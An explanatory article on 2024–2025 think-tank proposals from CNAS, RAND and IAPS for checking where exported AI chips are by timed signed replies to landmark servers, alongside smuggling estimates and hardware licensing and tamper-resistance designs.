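# Think-tank proposals for locating AI chips by ping, 2024–2025

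## Chip smuggling and what a timed reply can prove

Ping-based location verification is a proposed way to check that an exported AI chip has not ended up in a country that US law bars it from. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the round-trip time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. "AI chip" here means a data-center processor, such as Nvidia's H100, that companies use to train and run AI models. The US government restricts where these chips may go, but it has little means of finding out where they went once they have left the country. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at four American policy organizations proposed versions of the idea: the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and the Institute for Progress.

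### From the exporter to the data center

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, issued its first broad limits on AI chips for China on October 7, 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) widened them a year later to cover the A800 and H800, two chips that had complied with the first rule. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review license applications case by case for sales to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, with a presumption of denial for anything faster. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a sale to a company headquartered in China needs a license even when the company itself is located in another country.

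These rules apply mainly at the point of sale. Afterwards the chips pass from Nvidia to server makers, then through sometimes several layers of distributors and resellers, and BIS depends largely on the sellers to notice suspicious buyers. In the CNAS paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) argue that sellers have reason not to investigate too closely. The law threatens criminal penalties only for willful violations, and a company that never learns where its chips went can hardly have sent them there willfully. BIS had about $55 million for enforcement in 2024 and one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia. Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments reportedly limit its investigations inside China.

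Grunewald and Fist describe a case reported by the news site The Information. A Chinese company wanted about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a local shell company and rented space in a Malaysian data center. The chips stayed there for some weeks, in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect, before going to China. One-off visits can miss this kind of smuggling, because an inspector who came during those weeks would have found every chip at its documented location.

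Nvidia no longer disputes that smugglers have been moving computers with its chips into China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded this to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, according to Mollman (2026) in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. A few weeks earlier, BIS had announced new license requirements for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the commerce secretary had judged the risk of diversion to be higher than normal, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

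### How many chips

Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation rather than a count of chips. The simulation draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to get a spread of results.

The simulation covers two smuggling routes. In the first, vendors in China sell chips that shell companies have bought abroad in fairly small lots. Grunewald and Fist assumed 38 to 150 such vendors, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month on average. In the second, cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia order chips in bulk and send some of them on to China. Grunewald and Fist assumed one to ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 percent of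 them. They estimated a 75 percent chance that only the first route is in use, a 20 percent chance that both are, and about a 5 percent chance that the whole framework is wrong.

The estimate depends most on sales per vendor. The press reports that Grunewald and Fist collected suggest an average of about 200 chips a year per vendor, the bottom of their range. At that rate, seventy-five vendors would sell about 15,000 chips a year. At 130 a month, the geometric middle of the range, they would sell about 117,000. So the median depends on the assumption that large orders, which reporters found only a few times, are common enough to raise the average far above what the press has documented. That may well be right, since reporters probably miss the most professional smugglers. But Grunewald and Fist also concede that they modeled how smuggling could succeed and gave less thought to how it could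 fail. Their estimate is reliable only to about an order of magnitude.

A newer estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The unit measures computing power, so a chip newer than the H100 counts as more than one. For 2024 alone, counting individual chips, Epoch AI estimates 169,000, compared with 136,000 from the CNAS model. These two figures support each other less than they appear to, because one of Epoch AI's two methods uses the CNAS ranges for vendors and sales.

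Its other method starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips, and scales up to account for undetected cases. Epoch AI's central guess is that a quarter of diversion is discovered, but it allows for a range of 10 to 80 percent. Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the allegations. One rests on an inventory gap at the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, which had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia located the equivalent of some 86,000. Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), though Huang told the senators that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by the company.

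Customs records offer a check that does not depend on either model. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* treats this mismatch as consistent with large-scale smuggling, though customs figures can also disagree for more ordinary reasons. Evidence on individual shipments is far thinner. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, and considers its own figures almost certainly too low. The models imply billions of dollars of smuggling, but investigators can document only millions, and there is no record of which chips would make up the difference or where they went.

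### The timed challenge

A chip, unlike most contraband, can answer questions. The exchange that the researchers proposed has four steps:

1. A landmark server, meaning a trusted machine at a known place, generates a fresh random number, sends it to the chip and notes the time.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it.
3. The chip sends the signature back.
4. The landmark notes when the reply arrives and checks the signature against the public key on file for that chip.

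The time between sending and receiving is the round-trip time, usually measured in milliseconds. The number is new each time, so nobody can replay an old reply. A computer closer to the landmark cannot answer in the chip's place as long as the key stays secret, because only the right chip holds it.

Firmware is the low-level software built into a chip, which its maker can update after sale. Attestation is the chip's signed proof of its identity and the firmware it runs. With it, the landmark can check that it is dealing with a genuine H100 running the maker's own code, though Nvidia's version has limits. The chips already have the hardware they need to communicate, so Nvidia could add the timed reply through a firmware update, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025).

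GPS was not the first choice because its civilian signals are unencrypted and can be faked. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites researchers who did this with about $200 of equipment. The signals also often fail to get through data center walls.

The time turns into a distance by simple arithmetic. The message has to go out and come back, so the chip can be no farther away than a signal could travel in half the round-trip time:

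distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

IAPS writes the same rule using the one-way time, so it doesn't divide by two. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber and about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum. If a reply comes back after 10 ms and the signal went through fiber, the chip is at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km from the landmark. At the vacuum speed, the limit is 1,500 km. Either figure is a distance bound, which on a map is the radius of a circle around the landmark.

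Using the speed of light in fiber gives a tighter circle, but it assumes that the signal went through fiber, and a radio or satellite link could be faster. No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, so using that speed avoids this problem, but honest owners' chips must then reply faster to prove the same thing. In trials with real ping times, IAPS found that chips close enough to pass the vacuum test would often fail it, perhaps in more than half of cases.

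### Ruling places out and finding the chip

Real replies never reach these speeds, because cables bend and routers hold messages in queues. IAPS describes a packet from Moscow to New York that went through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki and covered 11,050 km, though the direct distance is about 7,500 km. If the reply came back the same way with no other delay, the round trip would take about 110 ms, and the fiber formula would put the sender within about 11,000 km, nearly 50% more than the true distance. The chip also needs time to compute its signature, and each millisecond adds 100 km to the fiber bound or 150 km to the vacuum bound.

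A detour, a queue or a deliberate pause lengthens the round trip, so it can only make the circle bigger. The chip is therefore inside the circle however much delay anyone adds, provided that no signal can travel faster than the assumed speed and the reply comes from the chip itself.

A landmark in Singapore could test a chip whose owner says it is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. The nearest part of China's Hainan province is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. If the chip replies in 10 ms, it is within 1,500 km even at the vacuum speed, so it cannot be in Hainan or anywhere on the Chinese mainland. If the reply takes 30 ms, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away at the fiber speed. It could then be in Guangzhou, or in Kuala Lumpur behind a congested connection, and the measurement cannot distinguish the two. A reply rules out Hainan and the mainland only if it arrives within about 13 ms, using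 the vacuum speed, or just under 20 ms, using the fiber speed.

AI Frontiers suggests that if an owner delayed a chip's replies, the area where the chip could be would become suspiciously wide, perhaps the whole globe, and that regulators could treat this as a warning sign. That is a reasonable lead for investigators, but it is not evidence that the chip is in China, because a badly connected data center in a permitted country produces the same result.

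This one-sided test may be enough to catch smuggled chips. IAPS separates the "anti-smuggling" problem, showing that a chip is not in a forbidden country, from the "general" problem of finding where it is. One fast reply to one landmark solves the first problem, even if replies to other landmarks are slow. The general problem requires several landmarks whose circles overlap in a small area, but delay enlarges every circle, so the overlap is often large. IAPS puts the precision of delay-based methods at 10 to 1,000 km. The more precise results come from algorithms that estimate the likely distance from typical network delays, whereas the formula gives only the maximum possible distance. But an owner can mislead these algorithms by adding delay, which would only increase the maximum distance the formula gives.

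Even the easier problem is harder near a border. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. A landmark in Gdansk could show that a local chip was not in Kaliningrad only if the whole round trip, including the time to sign the reply, took less than 1 ms assuming signals travel at fiber speed, or about 0.7 ms assuming vacuum speed. The method is much easier to use in Southeast Asia, where much of the reported diversion takes place, because long stretches of sea and land separate the region's main data-center hubs from China.

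A fast reply is also evidence of a chip's location only at the moment it arrives. The 2,400 H100s in Malaysia would have passed both a timed check and an inspection in their first weeks, and only repeated checks would have detected their departure. Location alone also doesn't show whether a chip is there legally. Since January 2026, an H200 in Shanghai may be there under a license, so someone has to compare the result with a record of which chips belong where. It is harder to detect a chip held illegally in a permitted location, because the rules also depend on who owns the buyer. Two chips in the same Malaysian server hall would produce the same round-trip times even if one belonged to a local bank and the other to the subsidiary of a company in Beijing.

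## The CNAS and RAND papers of January 2024: security built into the chip

Two papers published in January 2024 examined how to build a chip that stops working, or slows drastically, for an owner who should not have it. A timed reply gives a regulator information about a chip but does not stop it from working. CNAS published *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, on January 8. CNAS produced it with IAPS, according to IAPS's announcement, also titled *Secure, Governable Chips*. Ten days later, RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, an 81-page working paper by Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues, whose abstract appears in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in a chip or its housing that helps enforce or verify a rule about how people use the chip.

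Both papers considered offering chip companies access to export markets in return for security features. RAND's subtitle refers to technical solutions that would exempt chips from the entries on the US control list that cover advanced AI processors. If a chip could be restricted after its sale, the limits on selling it might not need to be so strict. CNAS wanted the Commerce Department to make "advance export market commitments," which would promise chip companies access to certain foreign markets if they added specified security features. The government might agree, for example, not to extend the controls to new countries. CNAS argued that because the controls cost chip companies so much revenue, such promises could fund the research without public money.

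### CNAS's security module

The CNAS design puts a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module checks that the chip's firmware and software are genuine and up to date and, where the rules require one, that the chip has a current operating license. If either check fails, the module blocks the chip from operating. The license is a key specific to one chip, and the manufacturer or a regulator has to renew it periodically. An authority could refuse to renew it after learning that the owner had obtained the chip in breach of an export agreement, or if the owner would not take part in a legally required verification.

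CNAS uses "verification" to mean that a chip's user makes a claim about the chip that someone else can check. Verification relies on a trusted execution environment, a walled-off part of a processor that protects code and data even from the machine's owner. A regulator can trust a measurement from inside this environment without seeing the user's code or data. CNAS presents this approach as an alternative to secret monitoring and back doors.

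CNAS's summary of the report gives two examples of such claims, the amount of computation in a training run and the dataset used. Neither concerns location, but a chip's location could be another claim to verify. With a license, a chip that failed to prove it was outside China could lose its key. Aarne later co-wrote the software-only ping design that IAPS published in May 2024, which can work without a license. Adding one would give owners more reason to cheat, since they will spend more to fake a location check when the penalty for failing is harsher. IAPS lists avoiding a remote shutdown among the motives for deceiving a regulator about where a chip is.

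### Features that exist, and whom they protect against

Much of what the module needs is already in commercial use. Apple prevents iPhones from installing unauthorized applications, Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers, and many multiplayer games use a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. AMD, Intel and Nvidia sell chips with many of the same features. CNAS concluded that current AI chips had some parts of its proposed architecture and that companies could probably add the missing functions with moderate effort.

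*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering review of 20 proposed mechanisms, draws on RAND's account to describe the security built into Nvidia's H100. Nvidia fuses secret keys into each chip at manufacture. When the chip starts up, it checks that its firmware carries a valid signature. It can then produce an attestation report for a trusted execution environment on the server's main processor to verify. The chip could use the same keys to sign its replies to a ping.

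Nvidia sells these security features mainly to protect customers who share cloud computers. If the features are used to enforce export rules, they must withstand attacks by the chip's owner, who may have a laboratory and plenty of time. CNAS concedes that companies do not typically design the commercial versions to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. It therefore distinguishes three settings, which it calls minimally, covertly and openly adversarial, and argues that the defenses should depend on the setting.

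In a minimally adversarial setting, where few owners would try to attack the hardware, a license delivered by firmware update may be enough. CNAS suggests this as an extra precaution for exports that the government already plans to allow to places with a high risk of diversion. A covert adversary would cheat if it could avoid detection. Making the chip tamper-evident, so that any attempt to open or alter it leaves a permanent mark, helps against such an owner if inspectors visit periodically. An open adversary does not care about detection, so the chip has to be tamper-proof, meaning that it resists the attack itself. CNAS treats this as a goal for later generations of chips.

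Smuggling makes these levels harder to apply because it moves a chip from one setting to another. The Malaysian shell company that bought 2,400 H100s would have looked like a minimal risk, or at worst a covert one, at the time of the order. A few weeks later the chips were in China, where a broken seal would probably go unseen. Tamper evidence suits a chip that stays where inspectors can reach it, but a chip that might be smuggled needs defenses that match the place where it could end up, which the seller doesn't know.

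### What the estimate of 18 months to four years covers

CNAS estimated that leading firms would need as little as 18 months, and up to four years, of involved technical effort to achieve adequate hardware security, particularly to make chips tamper-evident and tamper-proof. Ansari reports that Aarne, Fist and Withers allowed a further four years for the new chips to be deployed widely enough. The whole process would therefore take five and a half to eight years, and if the firms had started in January 2024, they would have finished between the middle of 2029 and the beginning of 2032.

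The estimate has since been applied more broadly. Ansari cites it as the time needed to build reliable counters of a chip's computation, and elsewhere applies it to several mechanisms that an international treaty would need, including cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. These are different engineering problems, even if they all depend on secure hardware.

The CNAS figure concerns how long it might take before a chip could protect its signing key from an owner determined to extract it, not when ping checks could begin. Ansari rates software-based location checks as "near-term," meaning that they need engineering but no fundamental research. Ping checks could therefore start years earlier, but until chips have that protection, the results would be less trustworthy in the places where smuggling is most serious.

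### RAND's offline licensing

RAND's paper discusses two mechanisms that could limit how people use US-designed chips. One of them, offline licensing, resembles CNAS's operating license. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the license as a cryptographic key from a regulator that expires after a set amount of computational work. The chip verifies the key and counts its operations against the allowance. When the allowance runs out, the owner has to request a new key.

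The scheme is "offline" because the chip does not need a permanent connection to the regulator. Someone can fetch a new key and carry it into a data center that has no internet link, a case that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) specifically allows for. A ping check needs a live connection to a landmark server, so it stops working if the owner unplugs the network cable. A licensed chip keeps using up its allowance even when it is disconnected.

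In RAND's version, as Ansari describes it, a chip with an expired license drops to 1 percent of its normal performance rather than shutting down. The 2,400 H100s from Malaysia would then have done roughly the work of 24, and a month-long training run would have taken more than eight years. As evidence that a company can sell hardware on such terms, RAND pointed to Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to switch on features already present in their processors.

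Under a licensing system, the regulator still has to decide when to refuse a license. Suppose the shell company in Malaysia had kept applying for renewals after the chips had gone to China. Each application would have come from the registered owner, and the new keys would have worked as well in China as in Malaysia. The regulator could have stopped this only by learning about the move some other way. CNAS acknowledges that its mechanisms would need some form of inspection and a system for tracking who owns which chips. A location check could give the regulator grounds to refuse the next key.

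A minimal form of offline licensing would need no new hardware. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update, perhaps within a year, to chips with three fairly common security features. The chip must verify its firmware, or the owner could install a version that ignores licenses. It also needs rollback protection, which stops the owner from restoring the old firmware. Finally, it needs secure memory that keeps its contents without power, to record which licenses have already been used. The one-year estimate is shorter than the CNAS figure of 18 months to four years because the firmware version accepts weaker protection against physical attack.

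### The fixed set

RAND's other mechanism, the fixed set, limits how many chips can work together. Companies train the largest AI models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so a chip that can't communicate quickly with many others is much less useful for training them. The manufacturer assembles a certain number of chips into a pod. Chips within the pod exchange data at full speed, but their connection to anything outside it is slow. The chips test for unauthorized changes, such as an extra chip in the pod or altered firmware, and shut down if they find any.

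CNAS discusses a similar limit of less than 1 gigabyte per second between a chip and anything outside its authorized pod. Ansari traces this limit to BIS's request for comments. One H100 can exchange up to 900 gigabytes per second with its neighbors over NVLink, Nvidia's fast chip-to-chip connection. The H100 already has the fast links inside a pod, but nothing enforces a limit at the pod's edge. Ansari rates such on-chip restrictions as speculative, the lowest grade on a four-point scale.

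A fixed set is supposed to reject new chips, but operators of large clusters regularly have to replace chips that fail. O'Gara and colleagues discuss an alternative in which each chip would check the identity of the chips it communicates with, up to a cap that a regulator could raise or lower. This is more flexible, but attackers could also target the instruction that changes the cap. In either design, a few compromised devices might be enough to connect groups of chips that are supposed to stay separate, whereas most other mechanisms would require an attacker to break every chip.

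Changes in training methods also weaken the idea. Ansari cites startups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are small by the standards of the leading companies, but a limit on fast links becomes less useful as training over slow ones improves. O'Gara and colleagues expect this trend to weaken cluster limits and checks on what a group of chips is computing more than other measures. Licenses and location checks are less affected because they apply to each chip separately, however the chips are connected.

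### Physical attacks

According to its abstract, the RAND paper analyzes the threats to these mechanisms, how attackers might compromise them and possible protections. The main difficulty is that the attacker owns the device. Rohlf (2024), who critiqued both papers three months after they appeared, names two broad types of physical attack. Fault injection disturbs a running chip so that it makes an error, and side-channel attacks infer secrets from signs such as power use or timing. Rohlf judges that a state able to obtain large numbers of the chips can usually carry out either type. A mechanism in firmware is cheaper and easier to update, but it is also exposed to ordinary software bugs.

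Rohlf's main test is how the effort of an attack grows with the number of chips. An attacker has to find a programming error only once if it lets the owner bypass the license on every chip of a given model, but has to repeat the work on every chip if each holds its own secret that must be extracted in a laboratory. *Near-Term Enforcement* relies on the same distinction: physical attacks on its firmware design might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

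But even a cost that rises with every chip may not be enough to deter smuggling. The 2,400 H100s cost about $50,000 each. If breaking one took $5,000 of skilled work, that would add a tenth to the cost of each chip, which many buyers would probably accept. Defeating the protection has to be expensive relative to the chip's price and the profit from smuggling it, and neither paper's supporters have shown that it would be.

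CNAS had cited the iPhone's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, as a similar technology that has held up fairly well. Rohlf objects that an adversary trying to escape export controls would put far more resources into the attack than anyone puts into unlocking phones. That seems right, although the phone example still shows that a manufacturer can keep a secure design in service for years under constant attack. Rohlf also argues that the mechanism gives no protection unless every export-controlled chip has it, since smugglers will choose the chips without it. That is too strong, because although unprotected older chips would remain available, buyers want the newest ones, and the older stock loses value with each generation.

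*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites both the CNAS and the RAND papers for the view that there has been only limited evidence of tamper-proofing working in practice. AI chips are particularly hard to seal because they produce a lot of heat and need very fast connections to their neighbors. Both the cooling and the connections have to pass through the enclosure meant to keep intruders out.

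A later design tries to avoid depending on the enclosure. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across the chip itself. Each block independently checks the license and controls a piece of circuitry that the chip needs, so an attacker would have to defeat a very large number of them. According to Ansari, one block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore use fewer than 400 million of the 80 billion transistors on an H100, or less than 0.5%. The chip has room for the blocks, but they have to be part of its design from the beginning, so this approach can't secure chips already in data centers.

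### RAND's place in the debate about location

Neither of RAND's two mechanisms uses a ping check or reveals where a chip is. RAND's working paper therefore supports claims about licensing, cluster limits and the H100's security features, but not about the precision of a ping check or the number of landmark servers it would need. Ansari takes those details from the IAPS design. O'Gara and colleagues also cite that design for an overview of chip geolocation, even though Kulp, the RAND paper's lead author, is one of them.

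Their paper grew out of an August 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. Kulp was a fellow at RAND, but the views in the paper are not RAND's. The paper covers four options and discusses the technical feasibility, possible attacks and open research questions for each. Ansari's later review rates much the same options, though it divides them somewhat differently.

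| Option in O'Gara and colleagues | What it would do | Closest technical ratings in Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable training and inference | Produce signed reports on how much computing a chip did, or on the model and data | Requires research and development |
| Verifiable cluster configuration | Show, or limit, how many chips are connected | Speculative for limits in the chip; near-term for limits on the surrounding infrastructure |
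| Location verification | Show where a chip is, or could be | Near-term for software pings; requires research and development for strongly tamper-resistant hardware |
| Offline licensing | Stop or slow a chip without a current key | Requires research and development |

Ansari alone made these judgments from the published literature, taking the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Ansari rated location checks above the two mechanisms RAND proposed, but partly because a software ping is meant to do less. It can report a suspicious chip without having to disable it.

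Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disabling is political, because it would give whoever controls the keys leverage over every country that bought the chips. Ansari therefore rates it as speculative, regardless of what engineers might achieve. CNAS had stressed that only a small number of allied countries would need to coordinate, since they contain the whole supply chain for the most advanced chips. That makes the mechanism easier to build, but it does not make foreign governments more comfortable running their data centers on keys from Washington.

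Some buyers might even welcome a location check. O'Gara and colleagues note that a US government worried about smuggling through third countries might extend its controls to those countries, and that reliable location reports, together with a way to deactivate diverted chips, could allow companies to keep selling there. BIS took such a step in the fall of 2026, when it introduced new license requirements for Malaysia, Singapore and other countries. An honest data center operator in Kuala Lumpur might find it easier to prove where its chips are than to wait for a license to buy them.

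## The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy design, May 2024

CNAS raised location verification in January 2024 as one possible use of a secure chip. Four months later, IAPS published a detailed design, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne. Brass had led the cyber analysis team at Cynerio, a start-up that protects medical devices, according to IAPS's *Compute Policy*. Brass and Aarne concluded that chipmakers could soon add a location check using software alone, and that the system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Later proposals reused much of the design and sometimes the cost estimate.

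Brass and Aarne first compared three ways to locate a distant machine. The machine can report its own position, usually from GPS; someone can infer its position from nearby cell towers, Wi-Fi routers or its internet address; or a landmark can time its replies. GPS is usually accurate to between 3 and 100 meters, and network clues to between 50 and 500 meters in most cities, but timing may be off by hundreds of kilometers. They chose timing because the more precise methods are easy to fake. Network clues also usually require an antenna on the chip, which has little room for one. Shao (2026) uses the same three categories in a legal critique of the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported chips. Shao argues that mandating any of the three methods under the bill's current wording could do more harm than good.

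### The general problem and the anti-smuggling problem

Solving the general problem of finding a chip wherever it is would help regulators trace missing chips and notice large unreported clusters. Finding clusters requires the most precision. An October 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. Brass and Aarne thought that detecting such a cluster would be impractical if each chip's position was uncertain by more than several kilometers.

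Such precision is hard to reach over the internet. In their data, the average round trip took about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai and 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, which are about nine times as far apart. Algorithms can correct for typical delays, and with excellent landmark coverage recent ones have brought the median error below 10 km. But most of these algorithms come from research on detecting whether cloud storage providers have quietly moved customers' data to a cheaper country, and a chip smuggler has far more to gain from cheating than such a provider does.

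Brass and Aarne cited earlier experiments in which interference caused large errors in location estimates. In one, added delays moved a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, and the manipulation usually escaped detection. In another, an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted the estimate by about 700 km. Brass and Aarne concluded that even the newest methods would not reliably locate every chip whose owner was trying to hide it.

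To detect smuggling, Brass and Aarne propose a hard time limit on the chip's reply. If the reply takes longer, the regulator cannot rule out a restricted location and may investigate. A smuggler gains nothing by slowing the reply, because a slow chip fails the test. This is the main reason Brass and Aarne consider this narrower problem solvable now. But a chip in a permitted location also fails if its connection is poor, so thescheme's usefulness depends largely on how many chips fail and how the regulator responds.

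Brass and Aarne also credit the researcher Lennart Heim with suggesting that regulators record how long each chip normally takes to reply and look for sudden shifts in that time. A landmark in Singapore would probably have recorded such a shift when the 2,400 H100s from Malaysia came back online in China, if their new owner had let them reply. Changing a data center's internet provider can also cause a shift, so a shift is a reason to ask questions but proves little by itself.

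### What the chip needs

Each chip needs its own securely stored secret key and a limited interface for answering cryptographic challenges. It also needs a small application to communicate with the landmarks. Besides the H100's security features, Brass and Aarne pointed to a control unit in Nvidia's processors, code-named Peregrine, that supports cryptographic operations. They thought that a firmware update could probably adapt this hardware for the purpose, and that AMD's chips likely had something similar. The "pure-software" design therefore relies on hardware that the chipmaker has already built in.

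In the first version IAPS describes, the chip starts the exchange by sending a message stamped with the current time, and the landmark compares the stamp with its own clock. This gives the one-way travel time only if the two clocks agree. An error of 1 ms changes the distance bound by 200 km, and the chip's owner controls the chip's clock. Brass and Aarne point out that the landmark can do all the timing itself, as in the four-step exchange described earlier. The chip then needs a reliable clock only if it is meant to shut down after going too long without a successful check.

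The design left most of the cryptography unspecified, including what kind of keys to use, where to keep them and how the chip and the landmark should identify each other. This is a substantial gap because the whole check depends on the key staying secret. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel doubt that it will if an adversary has physical possession of the chip. IAPS's *Compute Policy* page now describes the design as "reasonably tamper-proof," but the paper itself more cautiously described the check as valuable but not foolproof.

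### Where the landmarks go

The landmarks can be off-the-shelf servers. They need software to authenticate chips, calculate distances and coordinate with one another, and they should be in data centers with direct, fast internet connections, since every extra router adds delay. Brass and Aarne recommend stripping the servers down so they can run nothing else, and locking them in caged racks. Landmarks inside China would make position estimates more precise, but Chinese agents could get physical access to them, and the anti-smuggling check doesn't need them.

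A landmark can clear a chip only if the nearest restricted territory is farther from the landmark than the distance bound, so the area it can cover depends heavily on its location. Sydney is more than 7,000 km from the nearest part of China, so a landmark there could clear any chip that replied within 70 ms at the fiber speed. A chip in Perth, 3,300 km away, could meet that limit even if the network route were much longer than the direct one. For a landmark in Seoul, less than 400 km from Chinese territory, the limit would be under 4 ms.

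IAPS recommends several landmarks each for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe. In East Asia, parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe, each landmark would cover only one major city or subregion. Regulators could use fewer landmarks by ignoring areas unlikely to have large data centers. Brass and Aarne put the worldwide total at "several dozen" at most.

The institute bases its figure of 36 landmarks on initial investigations and does not list the sites. The number looks possible but tight. Four landmarks in each of the five easier regions would use 20, leaving 16 for all the difficult places, and Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Vietnam alone might need half of those.

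Other estimates of the number of landmarks needed run into the hundreds. An unsigned plan that builds on the IAPS design cites studies that used 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States, and AI Frontiers reports that good accuracy worldwide is possible with fewer than 500. These figures are for estimating a machine's location, which takes more landmarks than ruling out a country, so they don't show that "several dozen" is too few to detect smuggling. They do suggest how many would be needed to locate chips more generally.

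### Osaka, Tokyo and Shanghai

Brass and Aarne illustrate the check with real ping times and two imaginary Japanese companies, each of which has bought a controlled chip. The first installs its chip in central Tokyo. The second resells its chip to a restricted Chinese company, which installs it in Shanghai. The nearest landmark in each case is in Osaka, and Brass and Aarne assume for the example that there is none in Tokyo.

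The average one-way time between Osaka and Tokyo was 4.665 ms. At the fiber speed of 200 km/ms, the chip is at most 4.665 × 200 = 933 km from Osaka, and Brass and Aarne conclude that a location in China is implausible. From Shanghai the average was 24.24 ms, which gives a maximum distance of 24.24 × 200 = 4,848 km. A circle with that radius covers much of China, so the regulator cannot rule China out and has grounds to investigate. The table also lists the actual distances and the bounds at the vacuum speed.

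| Chip's location | Distance from Osaka | One-way time | Bound at fiber speed | Bound at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | about 400 km | 4.665 ms | 933 km | about 1,400 km |
| Shanghai | about 1,360 km | 24.24 ms | 4,848 km | about 7,270 km |

The Tokyo chip passes, but by a smaller margin than the example suggests. The nearest Chinese territory to Osaka is the eastern tip of Jilin province, about 960 km away. Another 0.14 ms of delay in each direction would have put that tip inside the circle. The circle already includes part of North Korea, which Brass and Aarne dismiss because the country has so little internet connectivity, and it just touches the Russian coast near Nakhodka. Nobody is likely to build a large AI data center on the edge of Jilin, and a real chip there would probably reply far more slowly. But a regulator could not quite use this landmark to guarantee that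 the chip is outside every restricted country.

At the speed of light in a vacuum, the Tokyo chip fails because its bound grows to 1,400 km from Osaka, which includes Shanghai and the port of Dalian. Shanghai is inside the bound by only about 40 km, but to exclude the rest of China as well, the chip's message would have to reach Osaka in about 3.2 ms. A straight fiber line from Tokyo could carry it in 2 ms, but the actual connection was too slow.

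The stricter test would fail the Tokyo chip because a chip in Shanghai might match the Tokyo time, which is barely possible. The Shanghai chip's signal would have to cover 1,360 km at an average of about 292 km per millisecond, or 97 percent of the speed of light in a vacuum, with almost no time lost at either end. Brass and Aarne themselves doubt that such a link is feasible, because converting a signal from fiber to radio or laser and back takes time.

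The measured times are much further apart than either bound implies. The reply from Shanghai took more than five times as long as the one from Tokyo, and about three and a half times as long as it would have needed over straight fiber. The example is good evidence that the check can catch a smuggler who plugs the chip into an ordinary Chinese connection, but weaker evidence that it can catch one who has prepared for it.

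### Honest chips that fail

The Tokyo result supports IAPS's warning that honest owners' chips might fail the vacuum test more than half the time. That figure came from a moderate amount of experimentation and is not an estimate for any particular country. The rate would depend on the number of landmarks and their distance from honest owners' data centers.

The 2024 forum post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* shows how loose a distance bound can get when a landmark is in the wrong city. It uses the median round-trip time between Microsoft's data centers in Seoul and the south of South Korea, which was 10 ms over a month. This gives a bound of 1,000 km at the fiber speed and 1,500 km at the vacuum speed, and a circle of either radius extends well into China. To rule out China from Seoul, a reply would have to arrive within about 3.9 ms at the fiber speed or 2.6 ms at the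 vacuum speed.

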